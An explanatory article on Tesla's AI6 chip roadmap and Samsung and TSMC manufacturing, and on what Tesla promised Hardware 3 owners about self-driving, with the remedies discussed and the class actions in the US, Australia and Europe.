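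The Taylor fab has at least begun to operate. In September, Farooqui (2026) reported in *Push to make Tesla chips sees Samsung's Texas fab begin production early* that work for Tesla had brought the start forward. The fab was originally due to start in 2024, so "early" can only refer to a revised schedule, and that autumn it was making only prototypes of AI5.

Samsung depends less on Tesla than it did. In July 2026, Yang reported in *Samsung Elec wins $200 billion Broadcom AI chip partnership, boosting foundry push* that Samsung expected its pact with the American chip designer Broadcom to exceed $200 billion by 2030. That total includes memory chips and packaging as well as foundry work, so it isn't directly comparable with Tesla's $16.5 billion. More customers should help Samsung's engineers improve the process, but should also leave Tesla with less bargaining power than it had when it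 agreed to use an empty factory.

### AI6 as planned

Tesla intends to use one chip design, AI6, in cars, Optimus robots and data centres. In a car or robot, one or two chips would run trained networks. In a data centre, Tesla would connect many chips and use them for training as well. TeslaMagz, a Tesla news site, suggests that these clusters could take over the role of Dojo, the training computer whose development Musk stopped in 2025. A single design spreads the engineering cost over more chips and lets Tesla move chips to wherever they are in short supply. But training needs higher-precision arithmetic and fast links between chips, and a robot would carry the circuitry for both without using it.

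Like AI5, AI6 is meant for robots and data centres first. IT之家's *马斯克：特斯拉AI6芯片有望创下单块晶圆可用算力的纪录* (2026) reported in June that cars would get it only later. Musk also said that AI6 could set a record for usable computing power per wafer. This measure combines the speed of each chip, the number of chips that fit on a wafer and the share of them that work, so it suits a company that can't get enough wafers. Musk's claim is a forecast, because AI6 was still in design and had no yield to measure.

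AI6's external memory will be LPDDR6, the generation after AI5's. On 1 October 2026 Musk announced cuts to the planned memory of both chips, with AI6's falling from 216 gigabytes to 144. According to 李, in *机器人也来“抢”芯片！特斯拉下调 AI5/AI6 存储规格，为 Optimus 量产让路*, Musk called the cuts the "only way" to get enough memory for Optimus production, even though Micron had granted Tesla a large allocation by July. He expected little effect on the robot because he thought bandwidth limits it more than capacity does, and 박 (2026), in *메모리 부족에 옵티머스 '다이어트'…AI6 D램 216→144GB*, adds that Tesla kept the planned bandwidth. 박 also points out that nobody can check this until AI6 and Optimus are in production.

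Tesla's production targets make the shortage plausible. 李 reports an eventual goal of about 20,000 robots a week, or roughly a million a year. If each robot used one AI6, a year's production would need 150 million gigabytes of memory. 박 cites a forecast by the research firm Counterpoint that all the world's humanoid robots will need 172,000 terabits (21.5 million gigabytes) in 2030. Tesla's goal alone would take seven times that, so either Counterpoint expects Tesla to fall far short or memory makers aren't planning for robots on this scale.

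AI6 should also rely less on external memory. IT之家 reports that Tesla will pair nearly half of the neural accelerators with SRAM, a fast on-chip memory. All of HW3's accelerators had SRAM, so Musk may have meant that it will fill about half of each accelerator's area. Either way, its capacity will be small. TSMC's 2 nm process stores about 38 million bits per square millimetre, so even 200 square millimetres of SRAM would hold a little under one gigabyte, less than 1% of the external memory. The SRAM could hold intermediate results and the most heavily used weights, but a network with tens of billions of weights would still have to load most of them from the external LPDDR6.

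### What "80 times" means

Tesla presented a new chip roadmap in early November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Tesla unveils AI accelerator roadmap, adopts new 'SI' branding* reported that the "SI" in the new names stands for "super intelligence" and that Tesla promised AI6 would have 80 times the computing performance of AI4.

The figure follows from the one for AI5. 快科技's *特斯拉SI系列芯片蓝图流出* (2026), a Chinese summary of the roadmap, explains that Musk gets AI5's factor of 40 by multiplying eight times the computing power by a fivefold gain from optimising the silicon. Musk has long said that AI6 will roughly double AI5. Doubling the first factor gives

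16 × 5 = 80

so the increase in raw computing power is probably about 16 times.

Press estimates of AI6's speed depend on which multiple of AI4's speed is used. 快科技 estimates AI4 at 216 to 576 TOPS and multiplies by 80, which gives 17,280 to 46,080 TOPS for AI6. Multiplying by 16 gives about 3,500 to 9,200. Nvidia's Rubin, a much larger data-centre chip that is already shipping, does 17,500 trillion 8-bit floating-point operations a second. AI6 would roughly match or beat Rubin on the higher estimate, but reach only about a fifth to a half of its speed on the lower one. Tesla hasn't said which number format its figure assumes, and low-precision formats can double or quadruple a chip's nominal speed.

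### Schedule and AI6.5

Tesla North's *Tesla AI5 Chip Coming in 2027, AI6 to Follow in 2028* (2025) reported the schedule Musk gave in November 2025. In March 2026 he said Tesla might tape out AI6 that December, according to Outlook Business' *Elon Musk’s AI Hardware Push*. Samsung expects to start volume production of its AI5 about a year after tape-out. If AI6 takes as long, a December tape-out would put it in volume production around the end of 2027 at the earliest. In early December IT之家 still described the chip as under development.

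Other reports give later or less certain dates. TeslaMagz reported that Samsung's 2 nm line was about six months behind and that mass production of AI6 had moved to late 2027. Electrek, citing the same delay, called even a 2028 arrival in cars and robots "increasingly tight". It added that Samsung had counted on AI6 to help its foundry reach a reported profit of 2 trillion won in 2026, which the chip was unlikely to do before its design was finished. IT之家 inferred that production would start in the second half of 2028. 快科技 gave 2029 to 2030 but did not make clear whether that was Tesla's date or a journalist's estimate.

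IT之家's date depends on Musk meeting his target of nine months between chip generations. That is doubtful, because Tesla's generations have so far come about four years apart. The target also fits poorly with the Samsung contract. With a new chip every nine months, AI6 would have several successors by 2033, so Tesla would have to either keep buying an old design or use the contract for later chips too. The published terms allow either.

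Tesla has also changed its plan for a second manufacturer. In November 2025, Musk said that AI6 would use the same Samsung and TSMC factories as AI5. Wccftech's *Tesla Pulls 2nm AI Chip Production Onto US Soil* reported that by April 2026 he had divided the work. Samsung would make AI6 in Texas, and TSMC would make an improved version, AI6.5, on its own 2 nm process in Arizona. This spares Tesla from making two versions of one chip behave identically, but it makes TSMC a weaker backup because AI6.5 comes after AI6. If Samsung's yields are poor, Tesla would have to wait for TSMC's chip or pay to adapt AI6 to another process.

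Terafab, the chip factory that Tesla is building with Musk's rocket company SpaceX, won't reduce this reliance soon. Musk is targeting volume production there in the third quarter of 2028 (Cherney, 2026, *SpaceX and Tesla’s Terafab targets 2028 for volume chip production, Musk says*), and the November roadmap doesn't assign AI6 to it. The project is already slipping. *马斯克的Terafab被传“进度赶不上雄心” 或需英特尔工厂救急代工* (史, 2026) reports that the Dutch supplier ASML postponed delivery of a lithography machine because the building wasn't ready, and that Tesla has discussed having Intel make its chips instead.

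## What Hardware 3 owners were promised and what they have been offered

Tesla announced on its blog in October 2016 that every car it was building had "the hardware needed for full self-driving capability". Those cars carried the Nvidia-based computer that HW3 later replaced. Tesla's order page described FSD as a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". At Autonomy Day in April 2019, Musk repeated the promise for cars with HW3 and said that only the software still had to improve.

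In early 2019 Tesla rewrote the order page to list particular functions, such as stopping at traffic lights and steering on city streets, and to state that the car did not yet drive itself. Most HW3 owners ordered after that change. For them, the promise of unsupervised driving is clearer in Tesla's publicity and Musk's statements than in the contract they signed.

Tesla kept its 2016 hardware promise once. When the older computers proved inadequate, it installed HW3 for free for owners who had bought FSD. The swap was fairly simple because Tesla had designed HW3 to fit the same slot and connectors. But when Tesla introduced monthly FSD subscriptions in July 2021, it asked subscribers with older computers to pay $1,500 for HW3. It cut the price to $1,000 after owners complained that they had already paid for a car with the necessary hardware.

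### From a free upgrade to a discount

HW3 owners could reasonably expect the same treatment, but Musk told investors in January 2023 that fitting AI4 into their cars would not be economically feasible. He said they wouldn't need it because HW3 would still drive much more safely than a person. In October 2024 he said that HW3 might fall short, and that Tesla would then upgrade FSD buyers for free. In January 2025 he said that Tesla would have to replace the computers of people who had bought FSD. He called this "painful and difficult" and said he was glad that not many people had bought FSD.

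On the April 2026 earnings call, Musk conceded that HW3 could not drive unsupervised. He said owners who had bought FSD could trade in their car for one with AI4 at a discount, or Tesla could replace the computer and cameras in their existing car. Bloomberg expected these remedies to be costly for Tesla.

Musk proposed to do the replacements in small factories in large cities rather than in ordinary service centres because there are so many cars. WinFuture cites an estimate that about 300,000 HW3 owners bought FSD. If Tesla had 30 sites and each converted 20 cars a working day (both illustrative numbers), converting those owners' cars would take 500 working days, or about two years. Converting all four million HW3 cars would take about 27 years.

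Tesla has published no price, date or location for this work, and it is unclear which computer it would install. Haberler's *Tesla HW3 Donanım Yükseltmesi Belirsizliğini Koruyor* (2026), a Turkish news report, says that Musk pointed to computers still in development, not to AI4, at the July 2026 earnings call. It found neither a timetable nor a commitment in Tesla's answers. According to a report that WinFuture cites, the most likely candidate was AI4.5, the interim chip that Tesla has reportedly cancelled. AI5 would be hard to fit without changes, because it reportedly draws enough power to shorten a car's range, and the HW3 slot was meant for a computer that uses less than 100 watts.

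Before the October 2026 call, shareholders used the platform Say to vote on questions for management. One question was when owners would know whether they could upgrade for free, and when Tesla would provide "a clear plan". *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026) reported that it ranked fifth, with 557 votes from holders of 652,900 shares. Tesla's head of investor relations read out nine questions but skipped this one, although at least two of the nine had ranked below it. No analyst raised the subject either. Tesla did answer a question about when customers' cars would drive unsupervised, which its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, expected around the second quarter of 2027, with FSD v15.

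At the shareholder meeting on 3 December 2026, an owner asked whether people who had bought FSD for an HW3 car could move it to a new car with AI4 and also get a discount for their years of waiting, according to 快科技's *马斯克宣布允许特斯拉HW3老车主转移FSD* (2026). Musk agreed. The caption to a video of the exchange, in 奇闻风向标's *马斯克股东大会回应HW3车主FSD可转移至HW4新车* (2026), gives his whole reply as "Yes". He named no discount amount, start date or conditions.

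Tesla has therefore neither confirmed nor withdrawn the retrofit offer. WinFuture writes that Tesla is now relying on incentives to buy a new car instead of retrofits, but this is the outlet's interpretation. Its report that Musk announced no computer swap at the meeting is a weaker claim, and 快科技 says only that the meeting left the status of the April plan unclear. Musk did discuss upgrading newer cars from AI4 to AI5, AI6 or even AI7 in reply to a Cybertruck owner, again without giving a price or a date, according to 财联社's *特斯拉股东会实录* (2026).

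Tesla first allowed the FSD transfer in 2023 as a one-time exception and then kept renewing it. Electrek's *Tesla extends its ‘one-time’ FSD transfer scheme once again* reported that, at an earlier shareholder meeting, Musk extended it for at least another quarter and said he would "play it by ear". Two days after the December 2026 meeting, Hale (2026) noted in *Musk Says Yes to an FSD Transfer for HW3 Owners* that Tesla's own page still listed the programme as having ended on 31 March.

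Owners have some reason to wait for written terms. InsideEVs' *Tesla Apparently Won't Let Cybertruck Buyers Transfer FSD Without Spending Another $20k* describes customers who ordered the cheapest Cybertruck expecting to transfer their FSD, then found that Tesla had changed the rules and they couldn't.

### FSD v14 Lite

The one thing HW3 owners have actually received is software. Tesla began releasing FSD v14 Lite in June 2026. It is a smaller network that Tesla trained to imitate the one on AI4, a technique known as distillation. Engineers run the large network, the "teacher", on a great deal of driving video and record its outputs. They then adjust the weights of the small network, the "student", to make

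average over all clips x of d(S(x), T(x))

as small as possible, where T(x) is the teacher's output for a clip, S(x) is the student's, and d measures how far apart they are. The student usually ends up better than a network of the same size trained from scratch, because the teacher's outputs carry more information than a record of what one human driver did.

Memory bandwidth limits how large the student can be. An HW3 chip with an effective 28 GB/s can read only about 0.9 gigabytes of weights per camera frame, compared with about 7.5 for AI4. Tesla hasn't published the size of either network, but if the AI4 version uses most of what its memory bandwidth allows, the HW3 version can have only about an eighth of the weights.

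A student this much smaller can copy the teacher well in common situations, which make up most of the training video. It has less capacity left for rare situations, which mainly determine whether a car can drive without supervision. The teacher it learns from also still needs supervision. v14 Lite therefore gives HW3 owners a real improvement in driver assistance after a long wait, but it can't deliver what Musk promised in 2019.

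Tesla posted on 29 April 2026 that it planned to release v14 Lite in other countries after the United States, Teslarati reported. Progress in Europe also depends on regulators. FSD still lacked EU-wide approval at the December meeting, where Musk said he hoped for it that month, so some Europeans who had bought FSD years earlier couldn't yet use its main functions.

According to WinFuture, Musk neither promised v15 for HW3 nor ruled it out, and he put the HW3 board at about 4% of the performance of Nvidia's H100. That is consistent with the chips' throughput, since one HW3 chip does 74 TOPS and an H100 does about 1,980 at the same precision, a ratio of 3.7%. HW3's memory bandwidth is less than 1% of the H100's.

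### Who the offers cover

Nearly all of Musk's promises since 2024 concern people who bought FSD outright. If the estimate of 300,000 buyers is right, they are about 7.5% of HW3 owners, so a full refund would be more affordable than the figure of four million cars suggests. 快科技 reports that they paid $8,000 to $15,000 each, so refunding all 300,000 would cost Tesla between $2.4 billion and $4.5 billion. Some early HW3 buyers paid less than $8,000, which would lower the total.

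Subscribers have a weaker claim. They pay monthly for software that they can see and cancel, and Tesla has promised them no new computer. The 2021 precedent suggests that Tesla would charge them for one. A subscriber could still argue that Tesla's statements about the hardware persuaded them to buy the car.

Musk's answer in December covered people who have "bought" FSD, but Tesla hasn't said whether that includes second-hand buyers. In a private sale FSD normally stays with the car, so these buyers may have paid the previous owner thousands of dollars for it without ever paying Tesla.

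The largest group, some 3.7 million by the same estimate, never paid for FSD. Tesla told them they could make their cars self-driving later by buying software, and now they can't. The loss of that option would show up mainly in resale value, which also depends on the car's age, its battery and Tesla's cuts to new-car prices. None of the remedies Musk has described would give these owners anything.

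### What one buyer would get

Take an American who bought a Model Y with HW3 in late 2022 and paid $15,000 for FSD, the highest price Tesla ever charged.

| Remedy | What the buyer would get | What the buyer would pay | What Tesla hasn't published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrofit | New computer and cameras in the same car | Nothing, on Musk's promise of October 2024 | Which computer, when, where, and whether it is still free |
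| Trade-in discount | A lower price on a new Tesla | The rest of the price of a new car | Amount, start date, eligible models |
| FSD transfer | FSD on a new car with AI4 | The price of a new car | Start date and conditions |
| Refund | Up to $15,000 | Nothing | Tesla has made no general offer |
| v14 Lite | Better supervised driving in the same car | Nothing | Whether v15 will follow |

A transfer is worth less than it seems. Tesla stopped selling FSD outright in the United States in February 2026, when a subscription cost $99 a month. At that price, a buyer who transfers FSD and keeps the new car for six years saves

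72 × $99 = $7,128

or slightly less than half of the $15,000. It would take more than twelve years to recover the full amount. The old car also loses FSD in the transfer, which may reduce what Tesla or anyone else pays for it. And the buyer still won't have a car that drives itself. Tesla began releasing v15 to AI4 cars on 21 November 2026, and 快科技 notes that drivers must still watch the road.

The retrofit would come closest to what the buyer paid for, if the new computer is capable of unsupervised driving. That is also uncertain, because Tesla has not yet shown that AI4 can drive customers' cars unsupervised.

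Tesla could object to a full refund because the buyer has had four years' use of supervised FSD. Its own subscription prices put a value on this. The subscription cost $199 a month until April 2024 and $99 afterwards, so from December 2022 to December 2026, assuming no later change,

17 × $199 + 32 × $99 = $6,551

A court that deducted this would award about $8,450. The buyer could argue that they would never have paid $15,000 in advance for something worth $6,551 over four years, and that they paid the difference for the promise. Individual buyers have occasionally recovered the full price. In 2025 an arbitrator ordered Tesla to return the $10,000 that Marc Dobin, an American lawyer, had paid for FSD.

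### The legal claims

The main American case is a class action over Tesla's advertising, which began in 2022 in the federal court in San Francisco. The plaintiffs argue that Tesla misled buyers by saying that its cars had the hardware for full self-driving and that a Tesla would soon drive itself across the United States. In August 2025 Judge Rita Lin certified two classes of Californians who had bought FSD. The first bought it between October 2016 and May 2017. The second bought it between May 2017 and July 2024 and had opted out of the arbitration clause in Tesla's contract.

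Tesla had objected that many buyers might never have seen the statements. Lin thought the court could presume they had, because Tesla sells directly to customers and communicates with them mainly through its own website and events. A further ruling on certification followed in October 2026, and Lin's definition of the classes may no longer apply. Certification decides only whether buyers can sue together, not whether the statements were misleading, whether buyers relied on them or how much less FSD was worth than they paid.

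Few HW3 owners stand to gain directly. Members of the first class bought cars with the older computer, and many of them later received HW3 for free. The second class covers the whole period when Tesla sold HW3 in America, but it includes only buyers who opted out of the arbitration clause. Most buyers never opt out of such clauses, and those who didn't have to bring their claims individually.

Tesla's central defence has been that it made a forecast in good faith. In an early motion, its lawyers wrote that "mere failure to realize a long-term, aspirational goal is not fraud". Tesla also points to its order pages and manuals, where it told drivers that they had to supervise the car. The defence was consistent with Tesla's earlier account of HW3, which, in IT之家's summary, was that self-driving needed more computing power than the company had expected.

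Musk's statement about the bandwidth makes this position harder to defend. If the chip has delivered about 40% of its published bandwidth since 2019, Tesla's statements about the hardware were partly wrong when it made them. WinFuture similarly argues that the law treats a hardware defect differently from a miscalculation of the computing power needed.

Still, the statement doesn't prove the owners' case. They would have to show that the fault mattered, and HW3 might have been too slow even at its full bandwidth, which is a third of AI4's. Tesla can also say that it didn't know about a flaw in another company's circuitry. That would be a good defense against a fraud claim but a weaker one under California's false-advertising statute, which also covers statements that a company should have known were untrue if it had taken reasonable care. A chip's designer can be expected to measure its memory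 bandwidth.

A claim based only on the defect faces other obstacles. Tesla's basic US warranty lasts four years or 50,000 miles, so by December 2026 it had expired for all but the last HW3 cars sold in the country. The warranty covers defects in "materials or workmanship", which California courts generally read to exclude design faults, and a flaw in every copy of a chip looks like a design fault.

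Australian law is more favourable to buyers. The law firm JGA Saddler is running a class action in the Federal Court there with the litigation funder Woodsford. The case covers both advertising and defects, combining the allegation that the cars lack the hardware for FSD with complaints about sudden unnecessary braking and battery range. Under the Australian Consumer Law, a company must have reasonable grounds for any claim it makes about the future, and must produce evidence of them if challenged. Tesla could rely on its 2019 design figures, but if its engineers already knew that the chip didn't reach them, that knowledge would count against the company.

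In Europe, owners are still preparing their claims. WinFuture reports that an initiative organised in the Netherlands has about 9,500 verified participants from 42 countries. They want refunds for FSD and compensation for their cars' lost value. The refund claim is mostly a contract question of whether Tesla delivered what it sold. European consumer law helps buyers because a seller's public statements count towards what the product must be able to do, even if the contract leaves them out.

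Time limits are the main difficulty. In most EU countries the legal guarantee on goods lasts two years from delivery, and even the last HW3 cars from Grünheide, built in spring 2024, are now past that. Dutch law has no fixed limit. The guarantee there lasts as long as a buyer could reasonably expect the product to work properly, which should help owners who bought in the Netherlands. Claims are also being prepared in Austria, where buyers have three years from signing to challenge a contract they entered under a mistaken belief, or thirty if the seller deceived them.

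The date Tesla discovered the fault could decide many of these cases, but Musk didn't give it. In most countries, a seller that knowingly conceals a defect loses the protection of the shorter time limits, and Tesla kept selling HW3 cars for about five years. Plaintiffs in the current lawsuits can ask the court to order Tesla to hand over its test results and its correspondence with the supplier.
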